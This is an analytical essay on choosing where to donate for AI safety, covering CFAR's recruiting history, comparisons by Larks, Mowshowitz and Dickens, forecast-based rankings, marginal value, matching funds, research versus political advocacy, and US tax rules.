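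It is hard to tell how much credit CFAR deserves for the Future of Life Institute. Four of the institute's five founders had attended CFAR workshops, and one of them, the physicist Max Tegmark, called CFAR "instrumental" in founding it. The institute's January 2015 conference led to a $10 million grant from Elon Musk for AI safety research. But Tallinn, another founder, was already discussing AI risk with Karnofsky in 2011, two years before he attended a CFAR workshop. A third founder, Victoria Krakovna, guessed that without the wider rationality community, some of the founders would most likely still have started something, but it probably wouldn't have taken the same form.

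These guesses come from success stories that CFAR chose. Open Philanthropy's own survey, which Eli Rose describes in *Introduction & Takeaways*, compared CFAR with other influences. In late 2020, 217 people answered questions about what had helped them towards work on humanity's long-term future. CFAR came in a "second tier" with OpenAI and LessWrong, behind 80,000 Hours and the writings of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, among others, which is a good result for a small organisation. However, respondents complained more often about groups associated with the rationality community than about others. Anyone whom such groups had driven away entirely was unlikely to be in the survey, which Rose acknowledges mostly captured successes.

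### What recruiting did to the workshops

Salamon now thinks the search for recruits made CFAR worse. In her December 2025 fundraising post for CFAR, she writes that she was scared about AI risk "all the time". She was most interested in guests who might work on AI safety, give money or spread the community's ideas, and was too tired to care much about people with other skills. Many guests came hoping that CFAR would make them better effective altruists, and staff often wanted them there for the same reason. She thinks this also narrowed the alumni community.

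Salamon's account also suggests that her selection criteria had a drawback for AI safety. One criterion was "thinking in MIRI-ish ways". Such people suited MIRI's research at the time, but the field would soon need many more people who understood deep learning. A recruiter who favours people who already share a theory is also unlikely to find those who would notice its mistakes.

The tension was most obvious in the workshops on AI risk for computer scientists. In a comment on CFAR's announcement of its revival, someone who had helped with the workshops called them explicitly part of MIRI's recruitment. Staff had deep personal conversations with guests and then met to decide which of them to rule out. The commenter said this could feel callous, but thought staff had handled it well and knew of nobody they had mistreated.

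The revived CFAR doesn't ask for donations on the grounds that it will help with AI. Salamon welcomes gifts from people whom CFAR has helped or who want to see it try the new experiment, and is wary of effective altruists looking for a proven way to save lives with their money. If the new approach can't pay for itself, she plans to close CFAR rather than return to the old one. She expected four workshops in 2026 to lose about $130,600 in total, or roughly $1,300 per guest if 25 people came to each, but CFAR later scheduled only two.

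### The dispute over the revival

Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR from 2015 to 2019 and was its longtime curriculum director, commented on the same announcement that he would strongly discourage friends and family from attending. He said some staff had not reliably put guests' interests first and had pursued other aims, often without saying so. He thought more than 95 per cent of participants had been unaffected, but he didn't trust the same people to have fixed the problem. When a reader asked for specific incidents, he said he was already being as specific as he could.

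Salamon rejected this description. She said she had always felt a duty of care and had generally told guests when she was trying to recruit them. She admits mistakes, mainly in how CFAR shaped its community and discouraged independent thought. Two former instructors, Renshin and Adam Scholl, publicly welcomed the revival, and Salamon says a sizeable majority of the people she heard from were enthusiastic.

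Praise from satisfied guests doesn't show that the workshops were harmless. If workshops harmed one guest in twenty, a random group of ten guests would have about a 60 per cent chance of including nobody who had been harmed. But outsiders can't check Sabien's accusation without details either.

Salamon did give figures for one serious risk, manic or psychotic episodes. Among about 1,800 guests, she knew of two episodes during or shortly after a workshop. She also knew of one among people who had been accepted but hadn't yet attended. She didn't say how many people were in that second group, so nobody can tell from her figures whether workshops raise the risk. CFAR advises people with a history of mania or psychosis to stay away or speak to a psychiatrist first.

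### Giving to CFAR for AI safety

CFAR probably did bring some people into AI safety sooner, and a few of them mattered a great deal. That made the 2016 grant a reasonable bet, especially since Open Philanthropy had said what it wanted to find out. That record is a poor reason to give now, because CFAR's best results seemed to come from programmes for people already interested in AI safety, and it has stopped trying to recruit them. About two-thirds of the new workshop is the old material, so some guests may still end up in the field, but that would be a side effect of the work a donor was funding.

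Donors who like the new workshops for their own sake can still support them, preferably after reading the exchange between Sabien and Salamon. Those who want more AI safety researchers should look for a programme that trains people for that work. They should ask where its graduates went to work, whether those employers make AI safer, and what happened to the applicants it almost accepted.

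## Ranking organisations against each other

A donor with doubts about MIRI or CFAR still has to find a better organisation to fund. Large funders regularly compare organisations but publish few of their reasons, so several individuals have published comparisons since 2016. Their conclusions often differ, largely because they use different criteria.

### Larks's reviews of research and budgets

Larks, a pseudonymous writer who works in finance, reviewed AI safety organisations every year from 2016 to 2021. He compared his role to that of a securities analyst, who studies companies for investors. Each year he read many of the field's papers, judged their value and weighed it against what each organisation had spent. He also asked whether researchers who didn't care about safety would probably have written the same paper. He had no formula for combining these judgements, and admitted that he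 had "failed to reduce charity selection to a science".

In the 2017 review, for example, Larks compared MIRI with organisations including the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a tiny group that studies AI alongside other dangers such as nuclear war.

| | MIRI | GCRI |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 2017 | About $1.9 million | About $117,000 |
| Work Larks liked | Papers on how agents should reason and negotiate | A survey of every known project to build human-level AI |
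| Reservations | Several papers mainly re-explained older results | Some papers mainly introduced familiar ideas |
| Larks's decision | A significant donation | A significant donation |

MIRI spent about 16 times as much as GCRI, so its research had to be worth about 16 times as much to be equally good value. Larks didn't claim that it was. He gave to GCRI because it produced a lot with little money, and he saw MIRI's work as a long shot that almost nobody else would attempt. A reader who cared only about output per dollar could have used the same review to justify choosing GCRI alone.

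The result also depended on what Larks counted as output. MIRI told him that some of its best work that year was a series of posts on its research forum about how agents can model one another. Larks wouldn't give credit for these until somebody wrote them up as papers, because outsiders could hardly judge them otherwise. He also refused to count logical induction, which he had credited the year before, although it had just helped MIRI win a much larger grant from Open Philanthropy. Under these rules, 2017 looked like a poor year for MIRI, but he acknowledged that counting the posts would have made MIRI look much more productive.

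A bigger problem arose in late 2018, when MIRI announced that it would keep most new results secret by default. Larks accepted that some findings might be too dangerous to publish, but an organisation could also be silent because it had found nothing. If donors funded secret work on trust, charlatans could take advantage of them, but if they refused, researchers might publish something dangerous to get money. Larks suggested that major donors could read the secret work and vouch for it, but he didn't know of any who did this for MIRI.

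He had given to MIRI for many years but gave it nothing in 2018. Two years later MIRI admitted that its secret research had largely failed. His decision turned out to be right, but he had no way to tell how the research was going, so he would have made the same decision if it had been going well.

Larks also looked at how long each organisation could survive on the money it had:

$$\text{years of reserves} = \frac{\text{cash and promised grants}}{\text{next year's budget} - \text{funding already committed to it}}$$

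Larks thought a year's reserves should be enough, and that an organisation with much more could stop caring what donors thought. One reader objected that a charity which raises money once a year and holds twelve months' reserves comes close to bankruptcy every year, and Larks conceded that eighteen months might be fairer. By 2021 MIRI had about $30 million and planned to spend $6 million a year, which gave it about five years' reserves.

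### What the reviews left out, and why they stopped

Larks mostly ignored publicity and political work, partly because papers were easier to measure. He also thought that campaigning to the public about AI policy probably did more harm than good, since it might turn AI researchers against safety. MIRI now spends much of its effort on that kind of campaigning. Under Larks's rules, MIRI's 2025 book would have earned no credit and might have counted against the organisation.

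New organisations did badly too, since they had little past work to judge. Larks was content with this because he thought that people who knew the founders should fund the early years, as with start-up companies, and that strangers should give once there was a record to examine.

Even a full record of papers may not be enough to rank organisations. In *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*, Alex Flint praised Larks for reading the work instead of counting it, but doubted that anyone could quickly tell which papers were deep. Even years later, Flint found it extremely hard to say which research from 2012 or 2018 had really improved people's understanding of AI safety.

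Flint also disputed Larks's view of how the field would succeed. Larks thought solving interesting problems would attract more researchers, who would solve more problems. Flint expected rapid growth to make deep work harder by default, much as adding employees to a company often makes it harder for anyone to get important work done. A commenter replied that researchers can ignore most of what others publish, and recalled somebody at MIRI who did roughly that. If Flint was right, Larks could rate a prolific organisation highly even though it was making the field worse.

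Larks later said that the reviews had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful work" and that he had never known how many people they helped. The reviews got many votes from readers, but so did posts that took much less effort. Some donors told him, sometimes years afterwards, that the reviews had influenced them, though they generally didn't say by how much. The highlight was a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, but Larks knew of nothing Suleyman had done as a result. Austin Chen of Manifund said he would consider paying for reviews of 2022 and 2023.

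By 2021, Larks also had many conflicts of interest, some of which he couldn't disclose, and he told readers to assume that he might have one with any organisation he reviewed. Others have surveyed the field since, but Gavin writes in *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* that directing donations isn't that survey's main purpose.

### Mowshowitz's list

The closest successor for donors is the long list that Mowshowitz published in 2025, based on his work as a recommender for SFF. He groups organisations by what they do, such as policy, mathematical research or campaigning for a pause, and doesn't rank them precisely. Each gets two labels:

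| Label | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Praise, but the donor should investigate further | Less certain than high | He knows enough to call it at least a good choice |
| Funding needed | Under about $250,000 | About $250,000 to $2 million | More than about $2 million |

The confidence label partly measures how much Mowshowitz knows about an organisation. An organisation can get a low rating because he had no time to investigate it, and his confidence falls somewhat if he last looked in 2024. He leaves out organisations he considers a poor use of further donations, but also some he doesn't know well enough and any that asked him not to include them. A donor therefore can't infer much from an organisation's absence.

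Mowshowitz rates MIRI "high" for both confidence and funding needed. He calls its book at least a modest success and says MIRI has accomplished a lot. He strongly believes it should have the money to pursue its own strategy, even where he disagrees, but tells readers to give only if MIRI's approach fits their own worldview.

That condition matters, because the Foundation for American Innovation gets the same two labels. It is a think tank that generally promotes new technology, and one of its AI specialists, Dean Ball, was a leading opponent of SB 1047, a proposed AI safety law in California. Mowshowitz thinks the think tank and MIRI both do useful work, but few donors would support both the think tank's policies and MIRI's call for a halt. The labels can help a donor choose between groups with similar aims, but they don't help much in choosing between a halt and a gentler approach.

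Mowshowitz wants donors to make that choice themselves. He tells them to use their own "theory of impact", meaning their view of which actions would lead to a better future, and not to fund an organisation if they think its policies are bad or its methods don't work. He also advises them to research in proportion to the size of the gift, and says small donors shouldn't let the search for the perfect recipient stop them from giving.

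His other main advice is to use local knowledge, such as personal experience of someone's work. He argues that the most obvious opportunities have probably found funding already, so whatever remains may be worse than it looks, a problem called adverse selection. Suppose 100 organisations apply to the large funders and 30 of them deserve money. The funders support 24 of those 30 and 14 of the other 70. Of the 62 they turn down, only six, or about 10 per cent, deserve money. An equally promising organisation that the funders have never heard of still has a 30 per cent chance of deserving it. A donor who knows why others haven't given is in a much better position than one who finds the same organisation on a list of unfunded projects.

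Local knowledge also creates conflicts of interest, and Mowshowitz declares several. His first two entries are his think tank, Balsa Research, and his blog. His top choice apart from these is Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the website LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley. He has known everyone involved for a long time, and he sits on the board of CFAR, Lightcone's former parent organisation, which still has some ties to it.

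That disclosure lists CFAR as a source of possible bias, so donors should treat any praise he gives it as an insider's opinion. His criteria also don't suit CFAR particularly well. As a recommender, he gave low priority to organisations that train or recruit people, because he saw plenty of direct work to fund and expected others to pay for training.

### Dickens's search for a pause

Michael Dickens (2025), in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, starts with a much narrower goal, a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe. He puts the chance of catastrophe at around 50 per cent and thinks no plan for avoiding it looks feasible, including a ban, but he considers a ban less bad than the alternatives. That judgement largely determines his ranking, which compares groups that campaign for a pause or strict regulation and hardly features technical researchers.

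In 2024 Dickens reviewed every AI policy organisation he could find, spending one or two hours on each and stopping as soon as he found a reason not to give. As a rule of thumb, he avoided anything Open Philanthropy had funded, because he thought Open Philanthropy preferred respectable groups that played down the risk of extinction. He can't have applied this rule strictly, since one of his finalists, MIRI, had received Open Philanthropy grants. Other donors instead worry about any project that the big funders have passed over.

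By 2025 Dickens liked MIRI even more. He thought its book launch had gone better than he would have predicted, and he preferred its policy research to that of any other organisation because MIRI asks which policies would prevent extinction, not just which ones would make a novel paper. He also gave MIRI a "stable preference bonus" because it had been his second choice in 2015 and a finalist in 2024, so he expected to keep liking it.

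Dickens's preference for MIRI has lasted ten years, so it is less likely to be a matter of fashion. But its persistence is weaker evidence because MIRI has moved from mathematics to campaigning in that time. Dickens may have noticed a lasting quality in how MIRI's staff think about the danger, or he may simply share their outlook. Either way, his opinion of MIRI in 2015 is little evidence of whether its present work will succeed.

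Dickens still planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which runs protests and letter-writing campaigns. He thought that someone should be doing both in the United States and that PauseAI US was the only group he trusted to do them. It was also small and had no support from grantmakers, whereas SFF was already matching gifts to MIRI. He would probably have chosen differently if he had considered only which organisation was better.

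One reader wrote that Dickens's reviews had inspired a large part of almost $30,000 in donations, 70 per cent of which went to AI policy groups. The main recipient was Palisade Research, which demonstrates AI systems' hacking abilities to policymakers. Larks rarely got feedback that specific. But even this reader couldn't say where the money would have gone otherwise, so nobody knows how much difference the reviews made.

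### An attempt to copy GiveWell

*'GiveWell for AI Safety'* describes a more systematic attempt, in which the writer spent about 20 hours trying to estimate how much good further donations to AI safety nonprofits would do. With more than 50 organisations to consider, the writer first sorted them by how their work was supposed to help:

- "Guarding" means checking AI systems and stopping developers from building or releasing unsafe ones. It includes safety tests, standards and campaigns for a pause.
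- "Robustness" means making the systems themselves safer, so that they can pass such checks or do less harm without them.

This distinction is separate from the usual one between technical and policy work. A laboratory that tests models for dangerous abilities and a group that lobbies for a pause both count as guarding, and both depend on someone being willing to stop an unsafe system. A donor who doubts that governments or companies would ever do so has a reason to rank both lower.

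The writer focused on robustness work meant for superintelligent systems and found 13 organisations, only six of which were publicly asking for donations. The writer was "pretty unsure how to rank" the six and thought that doing so would require high-quality, open evaluations by other people. The writer had spent 20 hours on the question and expected to reach quite different views after 100. Even with more time, GiveWell's approach would be hard to apply, because it relies on comparing results, and these organisations' most important results may be many years away.

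The exercise also gave an example of how concern about adverse selection can mislead donors. Timaeus, a small research group, got its initial grant through Manifund several months before Open Philanthropy funded it. A donor who treated the lack of a large funder as a bad sign would have passed it over. The writer suggested that Manifund let experts leave quick verdicts on projects, such as "Right idea, wrong team", so that donors could learn why others had not given.

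### Forecasting what a gift would change

In August 2026 an employee of FutureSearch, a company that makes AI forecasting software, tried to compare organisations by what they might achieve. For each of 18 AI safety proposals that were open for funding on 31 July, the software estimated the chance of reaching a particular goal by the end of 2028 if the donor gave none, part or all of the money requested.

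The goals differed, but each required an outside person or institution to take a public and costly step because of the project's work. The difference between the forecasts with and without the gift is supposed to show the gift's effect. Looking only at whether funded projects succeed would be misleading, because donors tend to fund projects that were likely to succeed anyway.

These five proposals show how much the results varied. Dividing the gain by the size of the gift gives the last column:

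| Proposal | Goal by the end of 2028 | Full gift | Chance with no gift | Chance with full gift | Gain per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US back its campaign statements | $1,000,000 | 39% | 70% | 3.1 points |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt two of its projects' results | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 20 points |
| PauseAI US | Ten members of Congress sign its letter | $450,000 | 7% | 15% | 1.8 points |
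| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Two official government proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 1.8 points |
| Timaeus | Two outside safety groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 0.5 points |

ControlAI, which campaigns for an international treaty, has the largest total gain of all 18. AI Safety Camp, which runs research projects for newcomers, ties for twelfth on that measure but ranks first by a wide margin in gain per dollar. Within a single proposal, the gain per dollar also depends on the size of the gift. The first $250,000 raises ControlAI's chance by 15 points, and the next $750,000 raises it by only 16 more.

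Two adopted research results and 250 parliamentarians aren't worth the same, so a donor shouldn't conclude that AI Safety Camp is the best choice. The FutureSearch employee similarly warned that the order of the proposals didn't show which were most worthy.

The choice of target also affects the gain, because a gift usually changes the probability of success most when the outcome is in doubt. If ControlAI's target had been 50 parliamentarians, it might have been almost certain to succeed without the gift, and the gain would have been close to zero. Tarbell and PauseAI US may have small gains partly because Tarbell's target was easy and PauseAI US's was hard. Whoever sets the targets can therefore change the ranking without learning anything new about the organisations.

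Nobody will be able to check the gains directly either. By 2029 people will know whether ControlAI reached its target with the money it received, but not what would have happened with a different amount. They can test whether forecasts of 70 per cent came true about 70 per cent of the time across many proposals, but that would not show whether the software had correctly estimated the effect of the money.

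The software ran an average of 78 searches for each proposal, far more than most donors would, but nobody contacted the applicants. It also gave little weight to warning signs that didn't affect the forecast, such as a serious management problem at a group that would probably reach its goal anyway. The exercise left out projects whose purpose didn't fit this kind of goal, such as a community workspace, and neither MIRI nor CFAR was among the 18. The exercise is most useful for making a donor state what a gift should achieve and ask how likely that result is without the gift.

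### Why nobody can give a cost per catastrophe prevented

GiveWell can rely on studies that compare places with and without bednets. Donors can't judge AI safety organisations this way, because an AI catastrophe would happen at most once. Nobody can rerun the past twenty years without MIRI to see whether the danger would be greater, and if the next twenty pass safely, people may never agree on who deserves the credit.

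Evaluators therefore count earlier results, such as papers, recruits or politicians' signatures, and then have to guess how much each of these reduces the risk. FutureSearch's figures imply that ControlAI needs about $3.2 million for each expected success in reaching its target. If a success lowers the chance of catastrophe by between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million, lowering the risk by one percentage point would cost between about $320 million and $3.2 trillion. An error of ten percentage points in the forecast would matter little compared with that uncertainty.

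Success at the earlier stage can even increase the risk. According to Dickens, MIRI's warnings seem to have helped motivate Sam Altman to start OpenAI, which he thinks made a catastrophe much more likely. An evaluator who counted the influential people MIRI alerted to the danger would have recorded Altman as a success. Dickens doesn't blame MIRI, because he doesn't think anyone could have predicted this, but a true cost per outcome would have to include it.

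The uncertainty matters less when two organisations are trying to do the same thing. In 2018 Larks compared GCRI with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, since both wrote mainly about strategy and covered several kinds of catastrophe. GCRI had spent about $140,000, while the Centre's budget was about $1 million a year. Larks wasn't sure that GCRI had produced less in total, so he judged it much better value. He could compare them without knowing how much a strategy paper reduces the risk of extinction, because any answer would have applied to both. He couldn't have used the same method to choose between GCRI and a protest group.

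### The criteria compared

| Criterion | Who uses it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Value of published research for the money spent | Larks | It leaves out campaigning and secret work, and past averages may not predict what new money will do |
| Whether anyone else would do the work | Larks, Dickens | Others may avoid the work because it isn't worth doing |
| Years of reserves | Larks | It can penalise careful saving |
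| Fit with the donor's theory of impact | Mowshowitz, Dickens | The theory may be wrong, and the ranking won't reveal it |
| Local knowledge | Mowshowitz | People tend to overrate their friends' work |
| Strong support from at least one expert | SFF, Open Philanthropy in 2017 | If enough experts look, one of them will like almost anything |
| Neglect by large funders | Dickens | The funders may have had good reasons to refuse |
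| A preference that has lasted for years | Dickens | The organisation may have changed completely |
| Type of safety work | *'GiveWell for AI Safety'* | It sorts organisations but doesn't show which is best |
| Change in the chance of reaching a goal | FutureSearch | The result depends heavily on the goal |

The same name near the top of several lists is weaker confirmation than a donor may think, because the lists aren't independent. Mowshowitz based his on work for SFF, the grantmaker that Dickens trusts most, and two of MIRI's leaders were SFF recommenders in 2025. All these people belong to a fairly small community and have read many of the same arguments about why AI is dangerous. Their agreement that MIRI deserves money is therefore weaker evidence than the same verdict from people who had reached it separately. Their disagreements can be more informative, because they share so many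 assumptions that the remaining difference is easier to find. For example, Mowshowitz and Dickens both rate MIRI highly, but Dickens gave his money to a group that he thought needed it more.

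## What an extra dollar achieves

Dickens chose PauseAI US over MIRI by looking for the highest marginal value, the good that the next dollar does. An organisation's record mostly shows its average value, the good it has done per dollar so far.

The good an organisation does per dollar on average can differ a lot from the good an extra dollar would do. Suppose an institute spends $1 million on a research team that does $10 million worth of good, and another $1 million on a conference that does $2 million worth. It averages $6 of good per dollar, but a donor whose gift would enlarge the conference gets at most $2 per dollar. A second institute that averages only $4 would be a better choice if it would spend the gift on a project that does $5 of good per dollar.

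### Room for more funding

Room for more funding is the amount an organisation could put to good use beyond what it already expects to receive. The amount depends on how much good a use must do to count. GiveWell imagines two malaria programmes that each need $5 million and do eight times as much good as giving cash to poor people, and a cash programme in Nigeria that could use $20 million. Room for more funding would be $10 million for a donor who requires eight times the value of cash, or $30 million for one who accepts the value of cash.

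Some organisations are limited by something other than money. GiveWell argued that Smile Train, a charity that funds surgery, was short of skilled surgeons. Earmarking a gift for surgery wouldn't solve this, because the charity can move its unrestricted money elsewhere. GiveWell instead asks a charity what it would do at several levels of total funding, then checks later whether it followed that plan.

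### Who else would have paid

A gift's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Suppose an organisation has room for $1 million, and small donors are thinking of giving it $200,000 between them. The effect depends on how a large funder responds. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compares three approaches:

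| Large funder's rule | Total if small donors give nothing | Total if they give $200,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill whatever gap remains | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Give $500,000 regardless | $500,000 | $700,000 | $200,000 |
| Match small donors' gifts | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |

If the funder fills the gap, the small donors save the funder $200,000, which it can spend on its next-best project. Their money isn't wasted, but it has in effect gone to a project they didn't choose, and they may stop giving once they notice. Matching their donations instead encourages them to give but leaves the organisation $600,000 short.

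In 2015, GiveWell advised Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation to fill all of the most valuable funding gaps at its top charities, and about half of the total gap. *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* objected that this treated small donors as opponents before they had done anything uncooperative. Karnofsky defended the advice in the discussion of *How should large donors coordinate with small donors*, arguing that full funding would have made the foundation's dollars do slightly more good but other people's dollars do less. The foundation changed its approach in 2016.

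Giving a fixed share also protects small donors less than the table suggests. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) points out that an unfilled gap may carry over to the next year. In its example, a $200,000 gift would leave next year's gap $200,000 smaller, so a funder that always pays half would give $100,000 less.

Donors who expect others to give less in response have a reason to hide their plans. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* describes a donor who disclosed a planned $1 million gift to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a health charity. GiveWell thought the charity should raise $6.3 million, while the donor wanted it to have more. If GiveWell had counted the gift towards its target, the charity would still have raised $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet and given at the end of the season, it would have raised $7.3 million.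 GiveWell raised the target to $6.8 million, so the charity got $500,000 less than if the donor had kept the gift secret.

### How much MIRI needed

MIRI tries to hold at least two years' reserves. It cancelled a fundraiser planned for 2024 because it expected to end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years. It had spent less than expected, and its investments had done well. When a reader asked why anyone should give to MIRI over other organisations, a member of its communications team replied that donors could reasonably wait for the next year's fundraiser. MIRI still welcomed gifts, partly because they would show whether donors who had funded its mathematics would also fund its campaigning.

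A year later, MIRI expected to have $10 million left and to spend about $8 million in 2026. It wanted two years of reserves, or $16 million, so it set out to raise $6 million. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), another research group, aims for 12 months of reserves. By that standard, MIRI would have needed $8 million, less than the $10 million it expected to have.

Whether MIRI had room for more funding depended largely on how valuable a second year of reserves was. Larger reserves make it easier to hire people and start long projects, and they give leaders more time for other work. But if a gift only adds to the reserves, MIRI may not spend it for years, so a donor should expect it to achieve less than a gift that saves a good team from closing.

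### What the gifts of December 2025 changed

By MIRI's first count in January, direct donations came to just over $1.6 million, which left it about $2.8 million short of its goal even with SFF's match. The anonymous donor's later offer of $2.9 million was close to that gap.

If the anonymous donor would have filled a gap of any size, MIRI would have reached its goal without the small donors, and their gifts saved the anonymous donor money. If the anonymous donor would have given $2.9 million anyway, every small gift increased MIRI's total. The size of the offer fits the first explanation somewhat better but isn't conclusive.

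Moskovitz's $10 million then made the small gifts less urgent in either case. All this money, plus the $10 million that MIRI expected to have left, comes to about $26 million, enough for more than three years at $8 million a year. Unless MIRI expands, it might not need an extra $1,000 donated in December 2025 until 2029. But MIRI plans to expand, and says the money lets it hire with much more confidence.

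The December donors couldn't have known any of this. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a rich donor would fill the gap should have valued a gift halfway between its worth to MIRI and its worth in the rich donor's next-best use. The small gifts may also have encouraged larger ones. A part-time SFF worker thought a lack of interest from other donors would make SFF less enthusiastic about MIRI in future, though there is no public evidence that the appeal influenced Moskovitz. After his gift, the case for giving MIRI another $1,000 was much weaker.

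### When a match is real

SFF had offered to match the first $1.6 million. According to the same SFF worker, any unmatched money would have gone back to Tallinn, so the condition was genuine. But the worker guessed that if MIRI hadn't asked for matching, SFF would have given it "less, but not a lot less". By asking, MIRI probably exchanged a nearly certain grant for a slightly larger one that depended on other donations.

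Once SFF had offered to match donations to MIRI up to $1.6 million, a gift brought in matching money only if other donors would give less than that in total. This looked likely for most of December. Donors had given about $515,000 before Christmas Day, and one observer had earlier projected a total of $368,000 by the deadline. In the end they gave $202,000 more than SFF would match, so no single gift smaller than $202,000 increased the match.

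A donor should also ask what the matching money would have done elsewhere. Let $v$ be the good a dollar does at MIRI, $w$ the good it does in Tallinn's next-best use, and $p$ the chance that donations fall short of the limit. Then a dollar given to MIRI is worth:

$$v+p(v-w)$$

If $v$ is 10, $w$ is 8 and $p$ is 60 per cent, the dollar is worth 11.2. The match raises the gift's value by 12 per cent, although "one-to-one matching" sounds as if it doubles it. The match is a reason to give less if the donor thinks Tallinn would otherwise have put the money to better use.

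### The case against thinking only about the margin

Mowshowitz warns donors against asking only what one more dollar will do. Suppose two organisations each run an excellent research team and a mediocre newsletter, and each has enough money for only one of them. The first pays its researchers and asks donors to fund the newsletter. The second pays for the newsletter and announces that its researchers will lose their jobs unless donors pay them. A donor who thinks only about the next dollar will fund the second organisation's researchers, and the first will learn that it would have raised more by putting its own researchers' jobs at risk.

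Mowshowitz thinks donors who insist on being donors of last resort are failing to cooperate with everyone else. He would give organisations with exceptional records extra money and freedom. He doesn't mind modestly overfunding them, because it relieves them of the pressure to raise money.

Donors can partly answer this objection by examining the threat. If the second organisation would close the newsletter before dismissing its researchers, a gift pays for the newsletter, whatever the organisation claims in its appeal. It therefore helps to ask how the whole budget would change with different levels of funding.

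It is harder to decide whether to fund an organisation in a genuine emergency. In 2015 GiveWell put filling the most valuable funding gaps ahead of giving other donors the right incentives, and the same reasoning supports rescuing the organisation's researchers. A small donor has little influence on how organisations behave, although many small donors following the same rule have a lot. A sensible compromise is to rescue excellent work once, but to refuse a second time if the managers caused both emergencies. Mowshowitz's argument also supports giving a well-run organisation some extra money, but it doesn't show that MIRI needs a fourth year of reserves.

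### One recipient or several

The simplest argument is that a small donor who wants to do the most good should give to a single organisation. If the next dollar does more good at MIRI than anywhere else, the thousandth dollar almost certainly does too, because $1,000 hardly changes what MIRI can do. Half the donation would therefore do less good at the second-best organisation. Investors diversify to avoid ruin, but that reason doesn't apply to a small donor, because AI safety as a whole doesn't depend on where one person sends $1,000.

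Unlike small gifts, large ones can use up the best opportunities. In GiveWell's malaria example, someone with $10 million should fund both programmes, since neither can use more than $5 million at the higher standard. SFF uses curves to divide money among applicants for the same reason.

Donors also have to avoid all making the same choice. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Philanthropic coordination* describes two donors who share a favourite charity but have different second choices. If each expects the other to fund the favourite, both may give to their second choice and leave the favourite with nothing. The page mentions a proposal by Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours that people give to any charity they think is among the best the community should fund. Donors can follow this advice by splitting their gifts, but the advice works just as well if different donors each choose one organisation.

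Splitting a donation does little harm when the donor can't tell which of two organisations is better. It may help if giving to both makes the donor follow their work more closely. A donor who clearly prefers one and is giving $1,000 has little reason to split the money.

### Research or political advocacy

In 2026, one effective altruist argued that individual donors should move their money from research charities to political advocacy, preferably through 501(c)(4) organisations. The reasons given were that companies can ignore safety research unless a law makes them use it, and that large funders pay for research but neglect campaigning for such laws. Individuals also avoid two obstacles that large funders face, since many foundations and donor-advised funds can't easily support 501(c)(4)s and other large funders worry about their reputations.

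The writer supported this with several figures:

- FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, raised more than $30 million in 2025, and MATS, which trains researchers, received nearly $40 million from Coefficient Giving.
- Only three of the 158 AI grants that Coefficient listed for 2025 appeared to be for policy work.
- The AI industry spent over $100 million lobbying the US federal government that year, while the largest AI safety 501(c)(4) spent $310,000.

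A commenter disputed the count of three and named five more recipients of policy grants above $1 million, including GovAI and the Center for a New American Security. The writer admitted that searching for the word "policy" wasn't a robust method, but said all five seemed to be 501(c)(3)s. The corrected figures still suggest that Coefficient gave little to 501(c)(4)s, but they no longer show that it had almost abandoned policy.

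The lobbying comparison is also rough. Companies lobby on many AI issues besides safety, and the $310,000 covers only one group's lobbying, not everything that safety advocates spent. One of the groups the writer recommended had started with $20 million from Anthropic. Even if the ratio of 300 to one were correct, it wouldn't show what an extra dollar achieves. An extra dollar might get safety advocates their first serious hearing in some congressional office, or it might be far too little to matter. Better evidence would be a named lobbyist whom a group could hire, or meetings it turned down for lack of staff. One person with five or six years' experience of lobbying said they couldn't find a job in AI safety to apply for, which suggests that money may be scarcer than people.

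The strongest objection came from a commenter who argued that the choice between research and advocacy matters more than legal form, and the writer agreed. MIRI, PauseAI US and Palisade all do advocacy as 501(c)(3)s, and the commenter thought all of them except perhaps MIRI were short of money. Changing the law doesn't always require lobbying, since protests, books and journalism can also influence politicians.

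A 501(c)(3) can do some lobbying too. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* explains a test, which most charities can choose, that lets an organisation with $1 million of relevant spending use up to $175,000 of it for lobbying. The limit for the largest organisations is $1 million. A 501(c)(4) has a clearer advantage in lobbying on a larger scale or supporting candidates. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025) says it may campaign as long as that isn't its primary activity.

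Advocacy groups are also hard to compare because much lobbying happens in private. ControlAI publishes more about its work than most, but it was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more, which excluded nearly all the donors the argument for advocacy might have persuaded. Laws can only require safety methods that somebody has developed, so even if the next dollar should go to advocacy, developing those methods still needs some funding.

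### What the tax deduction is worth

The writer advised donors to compare gifts that cost them the same after tax. The main example was someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a 501(c)(3). Under rules that began in 2026, the donor can't deduct the part of the gift that falls below 0.5 per cent of income, here $25,000. The remaining $975,000 reduces the donor's tax by 35 per cent of that amount:

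$$1{,}000{,}000-0.35\times(1{,}000{,}000-25{,}000)=658{,}750$$

The donor could therefore give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) at the same cost. The IRS's *Publication 505* confirms the 0.5 per cent floor. It also explains that people in the top bracket lose 5.4 per cent of their itemised deductions, so they save almost exactly 35 cents per dollar even though their tax rate is 37 per cent.

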